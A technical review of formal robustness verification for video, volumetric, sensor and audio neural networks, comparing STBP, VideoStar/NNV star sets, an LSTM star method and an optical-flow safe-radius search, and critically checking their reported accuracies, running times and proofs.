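The action-recognition network uses UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 classes. A network of this kind was only 50.84% accurate with 30 frames of 256 × 342 pixels. Varghese and colleagues then shrank the frames to 32 × 32 and kept five classes, which raised accuracy to 74.41%. All the verification results are for this reduced version. The full-size clips have about 7.9 million input values, roughly 85 times as many as the reduced ones. The driving network, trained on images from Udacity's self-driving-car dataset, also takes 30 frames of 32 × 32 pixels.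 It assigns the steering angle to one of three classes with 84.24% accuracy.

The last two networks process electron microscope images of small cubes of rat brain tissue instead of video, so the third axis is depth rather than time. Each cube contains a synapse, which the network classifies as excitatory (making the receiving cell more likely to fire) or inhibitory (making it less likely to fire). The cubes come from the Synapse3D dataset. *MedMNIST v2* (2021), which describes the dataset, reports that three experts checked the synapses on a single neuron and that the split into training, validation and test sets is random. The test synapses therefore belong to the same cell as the training synapses.

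One synapse network takes cubes with 32 voxels per side and is 72.88% accurate on 177 cubes. The other takes cubes with 64 voxels per side and is 73.01% accurate on 352. *Image Classification 3D*, a tutorial for the biomedical imaging library bioMONAI, prints the dataset's metadata, which lists 177 validation cubes and 352 test cubes. The two results therefore probably come from different cubes, so we can't attribute the whole difference between them to input size. The metadata doesn't list the number of synapses of each type, and Varghese and colleagues give no class proportions for the synapse or steering data, so we don't know how far these accuracies exceed what a network would get by always giving the most common answer.

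Varghese and colleagues name an 18-layer network, a ResNet-18 with 3D convolutions, as their largest model. But the networks whose layers they list have only two or three convolutional layers each, and they label no result as coming from the ResNet. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about deep video networks.

### Patches that follow an object

Varghese and colleagues (2026) propose *ST-Bench*, a benchmark for real video. An object detector, YOLOv12, draws a box around each object in each frame. A tracking program then follows the objects through the clip and saves each object's frames and boxes to a file. The verifier allows changes only inside the boxes, which is meant to model an attacker who can tamper with a car or a sign but not the rest of the scene.

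The March 2026 release of *ST-Bench* is an alpha version marked as work in progress. It covers UCF-101 and the Udacity data but has no boxes for the digits or the synapses, so the patches in those experiments must have come from elsewhere. Varghese and colleagues tried patch sizes from 1 to 10 but do not say which size they used for their main results.

A certificate for a box covers only changes inside that box, so it does not apply if someone puts a sticker on the road beside the tracked car. A bigger limitation is that the proofs cover only small changes in pixel values, equivalent to a faint tint on the object. A real sticker can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the largest ε in the main results is 0.1 and most of the successful proofs are at 0.01 or below.

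### Certified accuracy

The results include CROWN-IBP, a stronger baseline than plain IBP. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and traces only the final scores back to the input by linear relaxation, so it avoids most of the computation that full back-substitution requires. Each cell below gives certified accuracy in percent at ε = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, in that order.

| Network (accuracy on unchanged inputs) | IBP | CROWN-IBP | STBP-Lipschitz | STBP-Lipschitz, patch only |
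|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 frames of 8 × 8 (93.1) | 0 / 1.2 / 53.2 | 17.9 / 69.96 / 82.0 | 15.15 / 63.0 / 91.2 | 20.45 / 79.5 / 92 |
| MNIST, 10 frames of 28 × 28 (91.3) | 0 / 53.2 / 69.1 | 15.8 / 87.4 / 88.2 | 83.2 / 90.6 / 91.3 | 89.2 / 91.1 / 91.2 |
| UCF-101, five classes (74.41) | 0 / 0 / 20.03 | 0 / 2.07 / 49.93 | 7.3 / 18.36 / 48.6 | 12.3 / 19.36 / 61.9 |
| Udacity steering (84.24) | 0 / 0 / 70.0 | 0 / 5.61 / 84.24 | 0 / 74.26 / 84.24 | 84.24 / 84.24 / 84.24 |
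| Synapse3D, 32 voxels per side (72.88) | 0 / 19.77 / 72.88 | 0 / 71.75 / 72.88 | 1.12 / 72.88 / 72.88 | 72.88 / 72.88 / 72.88 |
| Synapse3D, 64 voxels per side (73.01) | 0 / 0 / 73.01 | 0 / 8.24 / 73.01 | 0 / 0 / 73.01 | 0 / 33.33 / 73.01 |

At ε = 0.1, no method certifies any inputs without the patch limit. With the limit, STBP-Lipschitz certifies 63.7% of inputs on the larger MNIST network and at most 7.24% on the other networks.

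If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels of an 8-bit image, and ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of a level. A stored 8-bit pixel can only change by whole levels, so for a network that reads such pixels directly, the perturbation set at ε = 0.001 contains no stored image except the original. The reduced UCF-101 frames are a partial exception, because one of their pixels can be an average of about 75 original pixels, and an average can change by a fraction of a level.

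The scale of ε is uncertain. In one MNIST experiment ε goes up to 3, which makes no sense if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Varghese and colleagues may have standardised the inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If so, ε = 0.01 would be at most 1.3 grey levels, because the standard deviation of values between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.5.

The results at ε = 0.01 matter most for practical use. At that value, if the attacker may change the whole frame, STBP-Lipschitz does well only on the larger MNIST network. It certifies 7.3% of the UCF-101 clips and none of the steering clips.

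### Better bounds or a weaker attacker

The last two columns of the table use the same verifier, so the difference between them is due to the patch limit. On the steering data at ε = 0.01, the limit raises certified accuracy from zero to 84.24%, which covers every clip the network classifies correctly. On the smaller synapse cubes, certified accuracy rises from 1.12% to 72.88%. On UCF-101 at ε = 0.001, it rises by only one percentage point.

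The steering result also gives a clue to the size of the patch. Limiting changes to the patch at ε = 0.01 certified more clips than allowing them everywhere at ε = 0.001, so it made up for a tenfold larger ε. If the program measures the first-layer radii by their Euclidean length, the bound grows with the square root of the number of neurons that the change reaches. Offsetting a factor of ten then means reaching about a hundredth as many neurons. On a 32 × 32 frame, that is a patch on the order of ten pixels. (The formula in Theorem 2 uses only the largest radius, and it could produce such a gain only if the patch covered a small part of each filter.)

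Comparing STBP-Lipschitz without patches to CROWN-IBP comes closer to testing the bounds, and the results are mixed. On UCF-101, STBP-Lipschitz certifies 18.36% at ε = 0.001 and CROWN-IBP certifies 2.07%, but at ε = 0.0001 STBP-Lipschitz is slightly lower, at 48.6% to 49.93%. It also does worse on the small MNIST network at ε = 0.01 and 0.001, and on the large synapse cubes at ε = 0.001, where it certifies nothing and CROWN-IBP certifies 8.24%. Across all six networks and five values of ε, STBP-Lipschitz does better in 12 cases, worse in 4 and the same in 14. In many of the ties, both methods certify either nothing or every correctly classified input.

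Even this comparison may favour STBP. In what Varghese and colleagues call the common setting, STBP assumes that every frame changes equally, while IBP and CROWN-IBP normally let the frames change independently. If the column without patches uses the common setting, some of STBP's lead comes from assuming a weaker attacker. The abstract's phrase "identical perturbation budgets" does not rule this out, since it may mean only that ε is the same.

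To isolate the closed formula's contribution, Varghese and colleagues compared the average interval widths of IBP and STBP-IBP layer by layer on the larger MNIST network, at three values of ε. STBP-IBP's intervals were about 1.20 times narrower after the first layer and 1.16 to 1.23 times narrower after later layers. This gain comes entirely from linking the frames, because without those links the formula is the same as IBP's.

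A factor of 1.2 is modest. It would result, for example, if the negative weights in every linked group added up to one-eleventh of the positive weights in magnitude, since (11 + 1)/(11 − 1) = 1.2. Filters like that mostly average the frames. The factor would be larger, about √3 or 1.73, for filters that span three frames and have random weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. A network trained on real motion might also gain more, but the ablation covers only the toy digits.

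We estimate that making the intervals 1.2 times narrower adds about 4 percentage points of certified accuracy on this network. The narrower intervals are roughly those IBP would give at ε = 0.0083 instead of 0.01. IBP certifies nothing at 0.01 and 53.2% at 0.001, and we assume that certified accuracy changes linearly with log ε between those points. STBP-Lipschitz certifies 83.2% at ε = 0.01, so nearly all of its lead over IBP must come from using a Lipschitz bound after the first layer. A verifier could combine that bound with an ordinary IBP first layer, but Varghese and colleagues do not report results for that combination.

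### The headline factor and figures that do not fit

Varghese and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 1.7 times that of IBP. They do not say which results this figure refers to, but two fit. On the small MNIST network at ε = 0.0001, certified accuracy rises from 53.2% with IBP to 91.2% with STBP, and on the larger one at ε = 0.001 it rises from 53.2% to 90.6%. In the same two cases, STBP's certified accuracy is only 1.11 and 1.04 times that of CROWN-IBP.

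Some ratios in the table are larger than 1.7: the ratio is 2.4 on UCF-101 at ε = 0.0001, and more than 50 on the small MNIST network at ε = 0.001, where IBP certifies only 1.2%. A ratio can be arbitrarily large when the baseline is near zero, so the percentages are more informative.

Some figures in the text contradict the table. Varghese and colleagues write that patch constraints improve the MNIST result at ε = 0.0001 from 49.32% to 77.05%. In the table, it rises from 53.2% to 92% for one MNIST network and from 69.1% to 91.2% for the other. They also claim more than 85% certified accuracy under patches for driving and medical imaging. These networks can't reach that, because certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, which is 84.24% for the steering network and about 73% for the synapse networks.

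Some of the reported percentages also don't match the stated sample sizes. With 1,000 MNIST clips, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.1, but 69.96 and 15.15 are not. With 500 UCF-101 clips, 18.36% would be 91.8 clips. Either the sample sizes are wrong or the percentages are not simple shares of the samples. The gap between 48.6% and 49.93% would be fewer than seven clips out of 500, which is a weak basis for ranking the two methods.

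A more serious oddity is that IBP's certified accuracy on the larger MNIST network stays well below the network's ordinary accuracy of 91.3% as ε gets smaller. It rises only from 69.1% to 71.0% when ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 (about a four-hundredth of a grey level). IBP's intervals shrink to single points as ε goes to zero, so its certified accuracy should approach the ordinary accuracy. STBP-Lipschitz certifies the full 91.3% at ε = 0.0001.

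On the small MNIST network at ε = 0.00001, CROWN-IBP certifies 82.25%, while IBP certifies 89.1%. This is strange because changes this small should leave very few ReLUs unstable, and linear relaxation is exact on the stable ones, so CROWN-IBP should do at least about as well as IBP.

One possible explanation is that the columns come from separately trained networks. IBP and CROWN-IBP are also names of training methods, and networks trained in different ways can have quite different margins. This is a guess, because Varghese and colleagues list a single accuracy per model, which suggests a single network. If the guess is right, the table compares networks as well as verifiers. The large jumps from the patch limit would still be informative, since the two columns that show them both use STBP-Lipschitz.

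### Running times

Varghese and colleagues ran the experiments on a machine with two Nvidia L40 graphics cards. They report no times for the small MNIST network. The times below are in milliseconds per input.

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | STBP-Lipschitz | STBP-Lipschitz, patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 frames | 4.8 | 35.8 | 23.4 | 17.1 |
| UCF-101, five classes | 72 | 272 | 488 | 332 |
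| Udacity steering | 128 | 487 | 207 | 182 |
| Synapse3D, 32 voxels per side | 2.7 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Synapse3D, 64 voxels per side | 7.4 | 20.7 | 19.5 | 12.8 |

STBP-Lipschitz takes between 1.6 and 6.8 times as long as IBP. It is faster than CROWN-IBP on three networks and slower on two, including UCF-101, where it takes 1.8 times as long as CROWN-IBP. In these measurements, the patch version is 12% to 35% faster than STBP-Lipschitz without patches on every network, although the appendix describes the patch version as the slowest.

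These times are all short enough that STBP could check patches in many positions. At 488 milliseconds each, 500 UCF-101 clips take about four minutes. A 10 × 10 patch has 19 × 19 = 361 possible positions in a 28 × 28 frame, and checking them all would take about six seconds per clip at the speed measured for the larger MNIST network. This would cover an attacker who can put the patch anywhere in the frame but keeps it there for the whole clip.

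There is also time to run a tighter method on these networks, so it is a pity that the comparison omits full CROWN. Varghese and colleagues left it out because it ran out of memory even on the smallest MNIST network, which has only 320 input values. This failure does not show that back-substitution is impractical for a network this small. The paper does not give the number of filters, but if the first layer has 16 at each position, it has 5,120 neurons. A full table of coefficients between two layers of that size has about 26 million entries and takes roughly 105 megabytes, while each graphics card has 48 gigabytes. Either the layers are much wider than this, or the program processed many clips and coefficients at once, which smaller batches could fix.

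### The comparison with VideoStar

VideoStar is a verifier based on star sets, which Sasaki and colleagues published in 2025. Varghese and colleagues compare it with STBP on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They turn each photograph of a sign into a 16-frame clip by repeating it with slight shifts and distortions that imitate camera movement. They then measure the share of 215 samples that each method verifies as robust.

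| ε | VideoStar, relaxed version | STBP-LJ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.16%, 222 s | 99.98%, 0.10 s |
| 2/255 | 74.88%, 460 s | 93.1%, 0.13 s |
| 3/255 | 57.21%, 1,044 s | 91.2%, 0.17 s |

The STBP column uses STBP-LJ, the unsound sampling variant, so its results are not certificates. Varghese and colleagues write that the two sound variants handle the same task in similar or less time, but give no percentages for them. The table therefore does not show that STBP proves more than VideoStar on this dataset.

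The two columns also describe different networks. The one used for STBP classifies 71.23% of unchanged clips correctly, while Varghese and colleagues quote 87.5% for VideoStar, measured on still images. A less accurate network can be easier to verify if its scores change less with the input. Most of the percentages are higher than their network's accuracy, so they can't be certified accuracy over all clips. Either misclassified clips must have been left out, or stable wrong answers must have been counted as robust.

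The 99.98% cannot be a share of 215 samples, because one failure would give 99.53% and none would give 100%. The 93.1% does not fit either, since 200 of 215 is 93.0% and 201 is 93.5%. All three VideoStar figures correspond to whole numbers of samples (196, 161 and 123).

STBP-LJ is 2,000 to 6,000 times faster than VideoStar. Varghese and colleagues took the VideoStar times from the earlier publication, so the hardware differs, but they are right that hardware alone can't explain the gap. They attribute it to the linear programs that VideoStar solves for each neuron, but STBP's closed formula replaces these only in the first layer. In later layers, VideoStar uses linear programs to track how neurons depend on one another, while STBP-LJ runs sample points through the network. Much of the speedup therefore comes from skipping work that VideoStar does to produce a proof.

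## Star sets for video, audio and sensor data

A star set records how each neuron depends on the input, so VideoStar has to solve linear programs to find a neuron's range. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

### How a star passes through a network

Take one pixel in two consecutive frames. It changes by α₁ in the first frame and α₂ in the second, and each change lies between −1 and 1 in some convenient unit. Two neurons read both frames:

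h₁ = α₁ + α₂ − 1 and h₂ = α₁ + α₂ + 1.

As a star, the pair (h₁, h₂) has the centre (−1, 1) and two basis vectors, both equal to (1, 1), with weights α₁ and α₂. This description is exact. Suppose the lead of the correct class is

max(0, h₂) − max(0, h₁) + 0.1.

The sum α₁ + α₂ runs from −2 to 2, so h₁ lies in [−3, 1] and h₂ in [−1, 3], and both neurons are unstable.

The exact method splits the star on the sign of h₁. Where α₁ + α₂ is at least 1, h₁ is on and h₂ is at least 2, so this part needs no further split. Where α₁ + α₂ is at most 1, h₁ is off, and the method sets the first entry of the centre and of each basis vector to zero. In this part h₂ ranges from −1 to 2, so the method splits this part on the sign of h₂, which gives three stars in total.

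| α₁ + α₂ | Values after the ReLU | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | (h₁, h₂) | 2.1 |
| −1 to 1 | (0, h₂) | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| −2 to −1 | (0, 0) | 0.1 |

The lead is never below 0.1, so the network is robust. The fourth combination, with h₁ on and h₂ off, cannot occur.

When a network has few inputs, many on-off combinations of its neurons are impossible. Each ReLU cuts the input set along a plane, and 50 planes can cut a five-dimensional set into at most 2,369,936 parts, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of 50 neurons. A video clip has thousands of inputs, and all the combinations can occur once there are at least as many inputs as unstable neurons in the first layer. Exact splitting is therefore much less promising for video than for small control networks.

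The approximate method keeps one star. It gives each unstable neuron's output a new weight, here y₁ and y₂, and confines each to the triangle around its ReLU:

y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ α₁ + α₂ − 1 and y₁ ≤ (α₁ + α₂ + 2)/4;

y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ α₁ + α₂ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 3(α₁ + α₂ + 2)/4.

A linear program then finds that the smallest value of y₂ − y₁ + 0.1 is −0.15. This occurs at α₁ + α₂ = −1, where the constraints allow y₁ to be 0.25 although the true output is 0. The result is therefore "unknown". IBP gives a worse lower bound of −0.9 because it lets y₁ be 1 while y₂ is 0.

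### Where the linear programs come from

To place a triangle, the verifier needs the lowest and highest input of that neuron. Finding each bound requires solving a linear program over all the weights, so a layer of m neurons can need 2m programs, the number Varghese and colleagues give for VideoStar. The programs also get larger, because every unstable neuron adds one weight and three constraints to every later program.

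A verifier can avoid solving some linear programs by also storing a lower and upper bound for each weight and using these bounds to estimate a neuron's range. The estimate is exact for the first layer under an ℓ∞ ball, but looser in later layers. Suppose the next layer of the example contains a neuron that computes y₂ − y₁ + 0.5. The separate bounds, [0, 1] for y₁ and [0, 3] for y₂, give a range of [−0.5, 3.5], so the neuron looks unstable. Two linear programs give [0.25, 2.75], so the neuron is always on and needs no triangle.

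The "relaxed" variants of the star method solve linear programs for only some neurons and use the quick estimate for the rest. This saves time, but these variants can then approximate stable neurons with triangles unnecessarily, and the error carries over to later layers.

Tumlin and colleagues compare the variants on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The table gives the results for 20 cases of one safety property, with a limit of 900 seconds per case. The interval results come from a commercial verification library by MathWorks.

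| Method | Verified | Violated | Unknown | Out of time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58 s |
| Approximate star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| Relaxed star, 50% setting | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 s |
| Intervals | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 s |

The exact method decides every case it finishes, but it timed out on nine, and the approximate method proved more cases within the time limit. The mean time of 58 seconds must exclude the timeouts, because nine runs of 900 seconds would alone bring the mean to 405 seconds.

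The relaxed variant took a little under half as long as the approximate one but failed to prove nine of the ten cases that the approximate one proved. On another benchmark in the same comparison, with 50 cases from reinforcement learning, it lost no proofs. The loss of precision therefore depends heavily on the network. This matters for video because the published VideoStar results on traffic signs use a relaxed variant.

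### VideoStar

Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez, Robinette and Johnson introduced VideoStar in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (2025). It adds one axis to ImageStar, the star set for images, so each generator (basis array) describes one direction in which a whole clip can change.

A 3D convolution filters the centre and every generator separately. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, a documentation page for the verification tool NNV, explains that keeping the array's shape lets the program use ordinary convolution. Flattening the clip into a list would require a dense matrix. For the 30-frame clip of 32 × 32 pixels and a first layer with 16 filters at every position, that matrix would have about 45 billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

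The number of generators matters more than the size of the network. *NNV* (2020), the paper on the tool's first version, describes robustness analysis of VGG16 and VGG19, image networks with more than 100 million parameters, but on small input sets derived from known attacks. A set that contains only mixtures of an image and its attacked version needs a single generator. An ℓ∞ ball over a clip needs one for every input value, so memory grows with the square of the clip's size.

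C3D, a well-known 3D CNN for action recognition, illustrates the difference between supporting a network and verifying it. VeriVITAL lists C3D among VideoStar's applications. Its usual input is 16 colour frames of 112 × 112 pixels, or 602,112 values. Storing the generators for an ℓ∞ ball around this input in full would take about 1.45 terabytes at four bytes per number, before the analysis reaches the first layer.

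C3D also uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region. VeriVITAL describes max pooling for ImageStar but doesn't list it for VideoStar, where the listed layers are 3D convolution, 3D average pooling, ReLU and other activations, and flattening. Average pooling is linear, so the verifier can compute its effect on a star exactly. With max pooling, different inputs in the set can have their largest value in different positions, so the verifier has to split the star or approximate the result.

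One remedy is to store the generators more compactly. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with a sparse version of ImageStar that uses less memory. Another remedy is to use shared perturbations, so that one generator can change a pixel in all the frames. For 16 colour frames of 32 × 32 pixels, this reduces the number of generators from 49,152 to 3,072. Unlike STBP, the star keeps tracking the shared change through the later layers.

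### What the VideoStar results establish

The largest reported test used 215 GTSRB traffic-sign clips. According to figures that Varghese and colleagues quote, the relaxed variant verifies 91.16% of them at ε = 1/255 and 57.21% at 3/255. GTSRB has 43 types of sign, so the sample may contain five clips of each, in which case rare signs count as much as common ones.

At the mean running times reported, verifying the 215 clips one after another would take about 13 hours at the smallest ε and 62 hours at the largest. Tumlin and colleagues also found that time grows with ε on a small image network, where a relaxed star took 6.1 seconds at ε = 1/255 and 34.9 seconds at 8/255. MathWorks's version of DeepPoly took about 10 seconds at every ε. Both tools proved all 25 test images robust at every setting, so the star's extra running time at 8/255 did not improve the result on this network.

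The quoted results do not separate the 92 clips left unproved at ε = 3/255 into those that ran out of time and those whose bounds were too loose. Clips that ran out of time might succeed on a faster computer, but the others need a tighter method.

Each GTSRB clip repeats a single photograph, so a network could recognise the sign from any one frame. The results therefore show that star sets can handle 16 frames at once, but not that they can verify a network that must compare frames to recognise an action.

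Tumlin and colleagues report a smaller test in *NNV3*, where VideoStar is called VolumeStar because it also handles medical scans. The test uses ten four-frame clips that zoom in on an MNIST digit. With a limit of 30 minutes per clip, the tool proved seven clips robust at each of ε = 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, in 35 to 38 seconds on average. It could not decide the other three because of over-approximation.

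Seven successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%, which is too wide for a useful estimate of the success rate. Neither the count nor the time changes as ε triples, which suggests that few additional neurons become unstable in this range. Tumlin and colleagues present these experiments as demonstrations of feasibility and write that more frames and larger images require more memory and time.

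*NNV3* brings the video method, which used to be a separate prototype, into one tool with a common format for properties. It also adds a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for a proof. The program draws random inputs from the perturbation set, trains a simpler model to approximate the network, and uses further samples to bound the simpler model's error. With 9,230 of these further samples, there is at least 99.9% confidence that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the computed set.

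This guarantee is more informative than that of STBP-LJ, whose sampled range comes with no stated probability. It still does not protect against an attacker, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If the harmful changes make up less than a thousandth of the sampling distribution, the computed set can miss all of them. Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on an object detector for single images, but not on video. Each property took about two minutes.

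### Sensor readings and sequences of varying length

Sensor data has far fewer values per time step than video, so star sets are more practical for it. *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, 2024) applies them to networks that estimate the charge of a battery and the wear of a turbofan engine. These networks return a number instead of a class, so a robustness property has to state how far the estimate may change. Pal also considers monotonicity, which requires, for example, that the estimate of an engine's remaining life fall as the engine is used.

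Recordings from sensors often differ in length, but an ordinary star has a fixed number of entries. Pal therefore adapted NNV's input, fully connected and one-dimensional convolutional layers to sequences of varying length. The star has one row per feature, such as temperature or voltage, and one column per time step. A fully connected layer applies the same weights to each column and a convolution slides along the columns, so both work on sequences of any length. Each proof still covers only one length, so the verifier would have to check eleven lengths for a sensor that sends between 50 and 60 readings.

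Tumlin and colleagues list this kind of analysis, over a bounded range of lengths, among the additions in *NNV3*, but they give no verification results for it. Their closest experiment uses a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment. Out of 62 properties, the approximate star method proved 10, found violations of 47 and left 5 unknown, in 0.29 seconds on average. The interval method from MathWorks's library gave the same counts. Most of the unproved properties on this benchmark therefore went unproved because the network violates them, rather than because the bounds were too loose.

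### LSTM audio classifiers

In *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, Pal and Johnson (2023) extend the star method to LSTMs. They verify three networks on two datasets. One network distinguishes white, brown and pink noise in half-second recordings. The other two, a plain LSTM and an LSTM that follows a convolutional layer, process Japanese vowels spoken by nine men. This second dataset is meant for telling the speakers apart, but Pal and Johnson describe its nine classes as vowels, of which Japanese has only five.

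The networks receive features computed from the sound, and the perturbations apply to these features rather than to the sound wave itself. The noise network takes two features per time step, the centre and the slope of the sound's frequency spectrum. The vowel networks take twelve coefficients per step over sequences of 7 to 29 steps, or between 84 and 348 input values. A real disturbance, such as a background cough, would usually change several features together over several steps, and a certificate covers it only if the resulting feature values lie within the perturbation set.

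Pal and Johnson use four perturbation sets, which allow changes to either one feature or all features, at either one time step or every step. When every step can change, the steps change independently, as in the ℓ∞ ball. The size of the change ranges from 50% to 90% of the mean value.

Pal and Johnson's robustness measure requires the lower bound on the correct class's score to be at least as high as the upper bound on every other class's score. Bounding the difference between two scores directly would give a tighter test, as it did for the toy network from Singh and colleagues. Percentage robustness is the share of test sequences that meet the requirement. Pal and Johnson suggest it as an indicator of global robustness, but it covers only the neighbourhoods of the test sequences.

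### The product of two stars

At each time step t, an LSTM updates its cell state c and its output h by

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ and hₜ = oₜ ⊙ σ(cₜ),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gates f, i and o and the candidate value g each come from a linear function of the new input and the previous output, followed by a curved activation, usually the sigmoid or tanh. Pal and Johnson rely on earlier star methods for the linear parts and the activations. A star can enclose a curve between straight lines, much as it encloses a ReLU in a triangle. No finite number of splits makes this exact, however, because the curve has no straight pieces. Pal and Johnson label their analysis "exact-star", which can't be literally true if the networks use these activations.

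The multiplication is a more serious problem. Pal and Johnson state that the entry-by-entry product of two stars is again a star, whose centre is the product of the two centres and whose basis places the two old bases in separate blocks. This is false. For one entry, let the two factors be p + aα and q + bβ, with α and β as the weights. Their product is

pq + qaα + pbβ + abαβ,

and the last term is not linear in the weights. The proposed basis also omits the factors q and p in the two middle terms. If the stars have n entries each, it has 2n rows, while the centre has only n entries, so the two cannot be added.

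The elementwise product of two stars cannot always be written as a star with linear constraints, because such a star contains the midpoint of any two of its points. For example, let one star contain the pairs (a, 1 − a) and the other the pairs (b, 1 − b), with a and b between 0 and 1. Their products include (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5).

Adding both sets of basis vectors to the same centre could repair the dimensions, but the result would be unsound. Suppose a gate lies in [0.2, 0.8] and a cell state in [4, 6], so their true product ranges from 0.8 to 4.8. The centres multiply to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the basis entries are 0.3 and 1. The resulting range is 1.2 to 3.8, which misses reachable values at both ends.

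A simple, sound alternative is to multiply the ranges of the factors, which gives [0.8, 4.8] here. But this loses any dependency between the gate and the state. A corrected version of Pal and Johnson's definition would lose it too, because the definition pairs every member of one star with every member of the other.

### The audio results

Each cell gives percentage robustness for changes of 50%, 70% and 90% of the mean.

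| Network | One feature, one step | All features, one step | One feature, all steps | All features, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, LSTM | 98 / 94 / 63.33 | 98 / 94 / 63.33 | 80.33 / 25.67 / 8.33 | 80.33 / 25.67 / 8.33 |
| Vowels, LSTM | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 68.21 / 50.29 / 39.02 | 74.86 / 27.17 / 8.38 |
| Vowels, convolution and LSTM | 96.82 / 96.82 / 96.82 | 97.39 / 97.10 / 97.10 | 49.13 / 34.68 / 26.58 | 65.89 / 18.78 / 0 |

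The networks are much more robust to a change at one step than to changes at every step. For the noise network, it makes no difference whether one feature or both can change. Pal and Johnson suggest that the first feature dominates the decision. Another possibility is that the second feature has a mean close to zero, so that even 90% of that mean is a tiny change.

Some of the vowel results conflict with the definitions. An attacker who may change all the features may also change just one, so the last column should never exceed the column before it. But at 50% it is higher, at 74.86% against 68.21% for the plain LSTM and 65.89% against 49.13% for the network with a convolution. This could happen if Pal and Johnson measured the changes against different means in the two tests, such as the mean of the first feature in one and the mean of all the features in the other. If they used the same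 changes for the first feature in both, the verifier must have made an error.

The plain LSTM classifies 346 of the 370 vowel sequences correctly and the network with a convolution 357, but the percentages for both networks correspond to whole numbers of sequences out of 346. Pal and Johnson may therefore have tested the second network on the sequences that the first one classifies correctly. The second network could misclassify a few of these even without noise, which would help explain why its results for a single step stay near 97% however large the change is.

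The running times are surprisingly short. The plain LSTM's vowel tests took about one second for each setting, or 3 milliseconds per sequence, on a laptop. By comparison, the approximate star method needed 690 milliseconds for an ACAS Xu case with five inputs, on a newer computer. The times also do not increase with the size of the perturbation set. Changing one feature at one step needs a single generator, while changing all twelve features at all steps needs up to 348. Yet at 50%, the larger set took 1.04 seconds and the smaller one 1.15. A program that carried all those generators through the LSTM and solved linear programs for each neuron should have taken much longer on the larger set. These times and the false product rule are reasons not to treat the audio percentages as certified results until someone reproduces them with a sound treatment of the gates.

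## Searching over optical flow for the smallest harmful change

Star sets and STBP are methods for proving that a network is robust on a fixed perturbation set. An earlier method, from *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2020), searches for the robust radius and measures it on the motion in a clip instead of on pixel values. It encloses this radius between a lower bound that rises during the search and an upper bound that falls. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), gives the details and describes the work as the first public one on robustness guarantees for video. In the experiments the two bounds stayed far apart, and the lower bound depends on an assumed Lipschitz constant.

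### The maximum safe radius

Optical flow is a field of arrows that shows how far each point of a picture moves from one frame to the next. Flow algorithms assume that a moving point keeps its brightness and that neighbouring points move in similar ways. Let the brightness change by fₓ per pixel to the right, by f_y per pixel downwards and by fₜ from one frame to the next. The horizontal movement u and the vertical movement v then approximately satisfy

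fₓu + f_y v + fₜ = 0.

Suppose the brightness rises by 4 per pixel towards the right and does not vary vertically. If it falls by 8 at a fixed position between two frames, then 4u − 8 = 0, so the picture has moved 2 pixels to the right. One equation generally can't determine both u and v, so each algorithm adds its own conditions. Wu and Kwiatkowska use the Farnebäck algorithm, which returns an arrow for every pixel.

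The program creates a perturbed clip by changing some of the flow values between two frames and using the altered flow to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one. The maximum safe radius is the size of the smallest change to the flow that changes the network's label for the clip. In the experiments, this size is the Euclidean length of the change over all the clip's flow values.

Optical flow omits some of the information in a video. If every frame becomes brighter by the same amount, the derivatives fₓ, f_y and fₜ don't change, so neither does the flow. A safe radius on flow therefore provides no guarantee against such a change, whatever its size.

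### From a continuous neighbourhood to a grid

There are infinitely many ways to alter the flow slightly, so the method checks only a grid. It allows each of the n flow values to differ from its original by a whole multiple of a step τ. Every possible flow then lies within a distance

w = ½√n·τ

of some grid point. Let R be the maximum safe radius and R_grid the distance to the nearest grid point with a wrong label. Wu and Kwiatkowska state that

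R_grid − w ≤ R ≤ R_grid.

The right-hand inequality holds because every grid point is a possible flow. For the left-hand one, some grid point lies within w of the nearest flow with a wrong label. If that grid point also has a wrong label, R_grid is at most R + w.

The "if" is where the Lipschitz constant comes in. Suppose the correct class leads by m at some grid point, and the scores of the correct class and its rival have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂. The lead can shrink by at most L₁ + L₂ per unit of distance, so the label stays the same within w of the grid point as long as

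w ≤ m/(L₁ + L₂).

The argument works only if this condition holds at every correctly classified grid point. For a one-dimensional example of how it can fail otherwise, let the lead be 1.02 − x, starting from x = 0, with τ = 0.1 and therefore w = 0.05. The label changes at 1.02, but the first grid point with a wrong label is 1.1. The formula gives a lower bound of 1.1 − 0.05 = 1.05, which is larger than the true radius of 1.02. The condition fails at x = 1, where the lead is only 0.02.

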